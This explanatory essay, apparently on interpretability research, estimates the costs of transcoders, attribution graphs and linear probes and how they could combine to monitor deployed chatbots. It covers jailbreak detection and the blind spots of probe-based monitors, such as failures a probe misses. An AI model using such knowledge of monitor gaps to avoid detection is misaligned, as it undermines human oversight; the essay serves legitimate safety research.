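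The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and Ameisen and colleagues trained it on about 16 billion tokens. That is six times the features and more than five times the tokens of the larger Gemma run. If Haiku had the same width and depth as that Gemma model, training would take about 123,000 H100-hours. This estimate is rough because Anthropic has not published Haiku's size.

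Other approaches can reduce the compute required. Single-layer transcoders have fewer parameters per feature, although Ameisen et al. found that they need more features to perform as well, which cancels out the saving. Graphs built from the model's own neurons, like those in *ADAG*, need no transcoder. Researchers who study popular open models can also download pretrained transcoders. The library from Hanna and colleagues lists sets for Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models with up to 27 billion parameters.

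A new model needs new transcoders, but after a small change to a model, the existing ones may only need adjusting. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited facts in a model and then adjusted an existing transcoder, which took 100 training steps on about 181,000 tokens for the smallest edits. Reusing transcoders is riskier after larger changes. Hanna and colleagues' library includes a demonstration that uses transcoders from the base version of Gemma 2 on its chat version. This avoids a second training run but could leave more of the chat model's computation in error nodes.

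### Computing and storing a graph

Building a graph takes one backward pass for every node whose inputs it shows. A longer text has more active features, and each backward pass covers more tokens. Doubling the length therefore roughly quadruples both the computation for a complete graph and the number of possible edges.

The transcoders that Zhao and colleagues trained for Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 active features per token, or 819,200 for a text of 200 tokens. A table with one four-byte number for every pair of these features would take about 2.7 terabytes. To avoid this, Hanna and colleagues' library by default keeps at most 7,500 features, less than 1% of those active on this text, so the table takes at most 225 megabytes.

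Ameisen and colleagues choose which features to keep by searching backward from the output. They compute the edges into the output, trace back from the most influential features found so far, update the ranking and repeat until they reach the limit on features. When they estimate influence, they treat features they have not yet traced as error nodes. The search finds the most important parts of the graph early, but it could easily miss a cause that acts through many weak features.

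A linear probe takes far less computation. The hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token. The model itself needs about 8 billion, roughly one for each parameter. Because the probe uses a hidden state that the model has already computed, it adds about one part in two million to the model's computation.

By comparison, 7,500 backward passes could take up to 7,500 times as much compute as running the model once over the same text. For 200 tokens, that would take about 48 seconds on an H100 at the speed Ameisen and colleagues assume. The real figure should be lower, because the backward passes skip the MLPs, which contain most of the model's parameters, and start at the target feature's layer instead of the last one.

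Two studies report computation times. *ADAG* computed 10,000 graphs in about six hours on four GPUs, or 8.6 GPU-seconds per graph. Its graphs are smaller than most because it keeps only neurons that contribute more than a set share of the output score, 0.5% by default. Wagle and colleagues processed 500 pairs of prompts in 22.8 minutes, or about 1.4 seconds per graph. But their graphs covered only early layers of a model with seven billion parameters, and a graph of the whole model would take longer. Their transcoders also had only 4,096 features each, compared with 131,072 for Zhao and colleagues.

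Memory is often a tighter limit than time. Hanna and colleagues' paper on the library recommends a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for the smallest Gemma 2 model and up to 40 for larger ones. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library leaves most of their weights on disk until it needs them. *Circuit-Diff* used a 48-gigabyte GPU and about 96 gigabytes of ordinary memory for a transcoder with 426,000 features, and the GPU's memory was still the main constraint. He and colleagues capped prompts at 550 characters because of limits like these, and many real chatbot conversations would exceed that cap.

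### Reading and checking a graph

Anthropic says it takes a few hours of human effort to understand a circuit, even for a prompt of tens of words. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. Most of this work is labelling and grouping the features. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. They also tried to group features automatically, by their decoder vectors or their edges, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed.

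Automatic labelling also takes compute. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that analysing what activates each of 1,000 features takes about 8 GPU-hours on an A100, an older GPU than the H100. Running the model over 24 million tokens and storing the results takes 5 GPU-hours beforehand, but only has to be done once. Examining how the features affect 15 possible next tokens adds 12 GPU-hours. At 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 features, analysing all 426,000 features of a transcoder like the one in *Circuit-Diff* would take about 3,400 GPU-hours. Analysing only the 55 features in a small pruned graph would take less than half a GPU-hour, and researchers could reuse the results whenever the same features reappeared.

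Testing a graph by intervention can take much longer than computing it. In one experiment, *Circuit-Diff* made 154,345 changes to a model's activations to study 24 edited facts. This took 10.3 GPU-hours in total, with a median of about 25 minutes of GPU time per fact. That median is roughly 175 times as long as *ADAG* needed to compute a graph, though the two studies used different models and hardware. A researcher with a specific hypothesis would need far fewer changes.

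### One graph for each output token

Each graph explains a single token, so a 300-token answer has 300 possible graphs. Hanna and colleagues write that researchers do not yet know how to combine many graphs into one account of how a model performs a task. Anyone building a general detector must therefore either reduce each graph to statistics that a classifier can compare or use a few graphs to find features worth monitoring.

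Training the classifier requires many graphs. The error counts and error rates in Zhao and colleagues' datasets imply nearly 300,000 labelled reasoning steps, each with its own graph. Computing these graphs at *ADAG*'s speed would take about 700 GPU-hours. The trained classifier also needs a new graph for every step it checks. Zhao et al. call their method "too computationally intensive to be intended as a practical, drop-in verifier" and present it as a scientific instrument. A user who only wanted to catch arithmetic mistakes might do better to run the calculation in ordinary software.

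Monitoring a few features takes much less work, because it needs no graphs once researchers have chosen the features. But those features may matter only on the prompts they traced. A possible solution is to look at connections that don't depend on any one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues define a "virtual weight" between one feature and another in a later layer.

V = (sum of i's decoder vectors for the layers between them) · (j's encoder vector)

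It measures how strongly i would affect j directly, without passing through attention or other features. The problem is that a transcoder has millions of features that all write to the same hidden state, so two features can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active on the same text. The researchers call this interference. To reduce it, they multiply V by

E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the features' activations and E is the average over many texts. This factor is the average activation of i, with more weight given to texts where j is strongly active. If V is 0.5 and i has an activation of 4 whenever j is active, the adjusted weight is 2. If the two are never active together, it is 0.

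Global weights were useful for studying refusals. The researchers examined which features feed into the "harmful request" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features for many specific categories of harm. Someone building a jailbreak detector could use such a list to choose features to monitor, without tracing an example from every category. But Ameisen and colleagues generally found global connections hard to understand.

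The adjustment also hides connections in which one feature keeps another inactive. If the "known answer" features in the Karpathy case completely suppress the "can't answer" features, the two are never active together and their adjusted weight is 0, however strong the connection is. A search of the adjusted weights could therefore miss the mechanism behind the hallucination.

### Automating the reading

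*ADAG* tries to automate the whole process of interpreting a graph. For every neuron, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. Looking only at the text around the token where a neuron is active would miss much of this information, because outside the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain why a neuron was active.

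The method groups neurons that have both similar inputs and similar outputs, using the harmonic mean of the two similarities. An input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of only 0.18. Neurons that respond to the same words but promote different answers therefore tend to end up in separate groups. In a test on questions about state capitals with 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

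One language model then describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's inputs and output effects from the description alone. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values. On eight groups from the capitals questions, automatic descriptions of the inputs scored 0.774 on average, compared with 0.779 for human descriptions. For output effects, the automatic descriptions scored 0.812, compared with 0.648 for the human ones. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because *ADAG* generates several for each group and keeps the one with the highest score.

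A high score means that a description predicts the attributions, but the attributions themselves could still be misleading about what the model does. *ADAG* also applied the method to a jailbreak that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice, and found groups of neurons that could be used to steer the model's response. This test is more relevant to diagnosing failures than the capitals test, but it covers only one jailbreak, which other researchers had already studied.

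Birardi and Paulo's paper is a revised version of the probe-prompting study whose earlier interventions worked about as well on random features as on chosen ones. A "probe prompt" here is a short test sentence, not a classifier. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model writes four or five related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The software records where each feature is most active in these prompts, then assigns it a role by fixed rules. A feature that is always most active on "Texas" becomes a Texas feature. One that is most active on words such as "is", just before "Austin", becomes a "say Austin" feature. Anyone can check which rule produced a grouping.

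On the Dallas graph, the method automatically placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, which accounted for 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output. A published human annotation of the same graph used 21 features in five groups and accounted for 30%, but it may be easier to understand.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one entity and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They compared the results with changes to the same number of random features in the same layers:

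| Type of question | Pairs tested | Success with grouped features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

This is much better evidence than the earlier interventions gave, because the model had to produce a particular new answer, which random changes rarely achieved. The labels were also less useful on some subjects than others. The team developed the method on state capitals, and it worked much less well on founders and painters.

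A researcher who makes a single attempt should expect a lower success rate than those reported. For each pair, the team tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a strength that worked when the default strength failed, and counted the best result. The default combination of all three groups was the best choice for only 15% of the state pairs. The team ran a similar search for random features, so the comparison between the columns is fair.

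Human and automatic labels performed about equally well in the one direct comparison. With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups redirected 40 of 49 other states to Austin, and the human groups redirected 38. The human labels covered only the Dallas side of each swap, because nobody had annotated graphs for the other states. Choosing the most influential features without regard to meaning worked for at most 6 states, even with about 100 features per swap, so the labels are useful for more than finding influential features.

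Birardi and Paulo report that their pipeline takes 14 to 24 minutes per graph on one L4, a relatively inexpensive GPU. This replaces about two hours of a person's work, but only the grouping and labelling. All four types of question ask for a fact that the model can reach in two steps. The groups describe concepts that are active in the graph, so better labels can't reveal a cause that the graph leaves out.

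### Using a probe to decide what to trace

Probes are closer to everyday use than graphs. Researchers are already adapting them for deployed chatbots, as in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the approaches it is investing in, separately from interpretability research such as circuit tracing. Researchers can still combine probes with circuit tracing by running a probe on every output and tracing only the outputs it flags.

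Suppose a model with eight billion parameters produces a million outputs of 300 tokens each. A probe flags 0.1% of them, and researchers compute one graph for each of the 1,000 flagged outputs. These are the approximate costs:

| Task | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Run the probe on every output | As much arithmetic as generating 150 tokens | 4,096 multiplications per token |
| Compute 1,000 graphs | 2.4 to 13 GPU-hours | 8.6 seconds per neuron graph, or up to 48 seconds per transcoder graph |
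| Group and label the features automatically | 230 to 400 GPU-hours | 14 to 24 minutes per graph |
| Test every graph by intervention | 420 GPU-hours | 0.42 GPU-hours per graph |
| Read every graph by hand | 2,000 hours of work | Two hours per graph |

The estimates assume that suitable transcoders already exist and that the traced texts are short. The upper figure for computing the graphs assumes texts of about 200 tokens. With the same limit on features, a text ten times as long would take at least ten times as much computation. The GPU-hours come from different types of GPU, so adding them up would be misleading. The intervention figure comes from a study of edited facts, and tests of other failures could need more or less time.

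Running the probe on all one million outputs takes about as much arithmetic as generating half of one output. Reading 1,000 graphs takes one person about a year of full-time work. Without the probe, generating a graph for every output would take 2,400 to 13,000 GPU-hours, which a large company could afford. But reading them would take two million hours, or about 1,000 years of full-time work for one person, and faster graph software would do little to reduce that.

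Researchers would therefore have to read a sample. Reading twenty graphs would take about 40 hours, and automatic grouping could help them choose twenty that look different from one another. They would also have to decide which token to trace in each output. They could choose the token with the highest probe score, but the cause may lie earlier. In the jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the model had failed to connect the forbidden word with the request before it began to give instructions. Tracing three tokens per output would triple the work.

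The second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't recover failures that the probe missed. Suppose that 500 of the million outputs are real failures and the probe catches 400 of them. The 1,000 flagged outputs then include 600 false alarms, so 40% of the flags are correct. A graph classifier that kept 90% of the real failures and removed 80% of the false alarms would leave 360 failures and 120 false alarms, so 75% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the share of all failures caught would fall from 80% to 72%. No published study reports figures like these for a probe followed by attribution graphs, so the classifier's figures here are invented.

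Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more failures but require more graphs. If the probe flagged 1% of outputs instead of 0.1%, computing the graphs would take 24 to 130 GPU-hours, which is still manageable. Reading them all would take 20,000 hours, so the lower threshold would make sense only if a classifier sorted the graphs first.

The 100 missed failures are hard to find by random sampling, because 10,000 unflagged outputs would contain only about one. They may also be of a different kind from those the probe caught. For example, a hallucination probe that works mainly on guesses about obscure people would flag few mistakes like the one about Karpathy. Researchers could then trace all 1,000 flagged outputs without learning that misplaced recognition also causes false answers.
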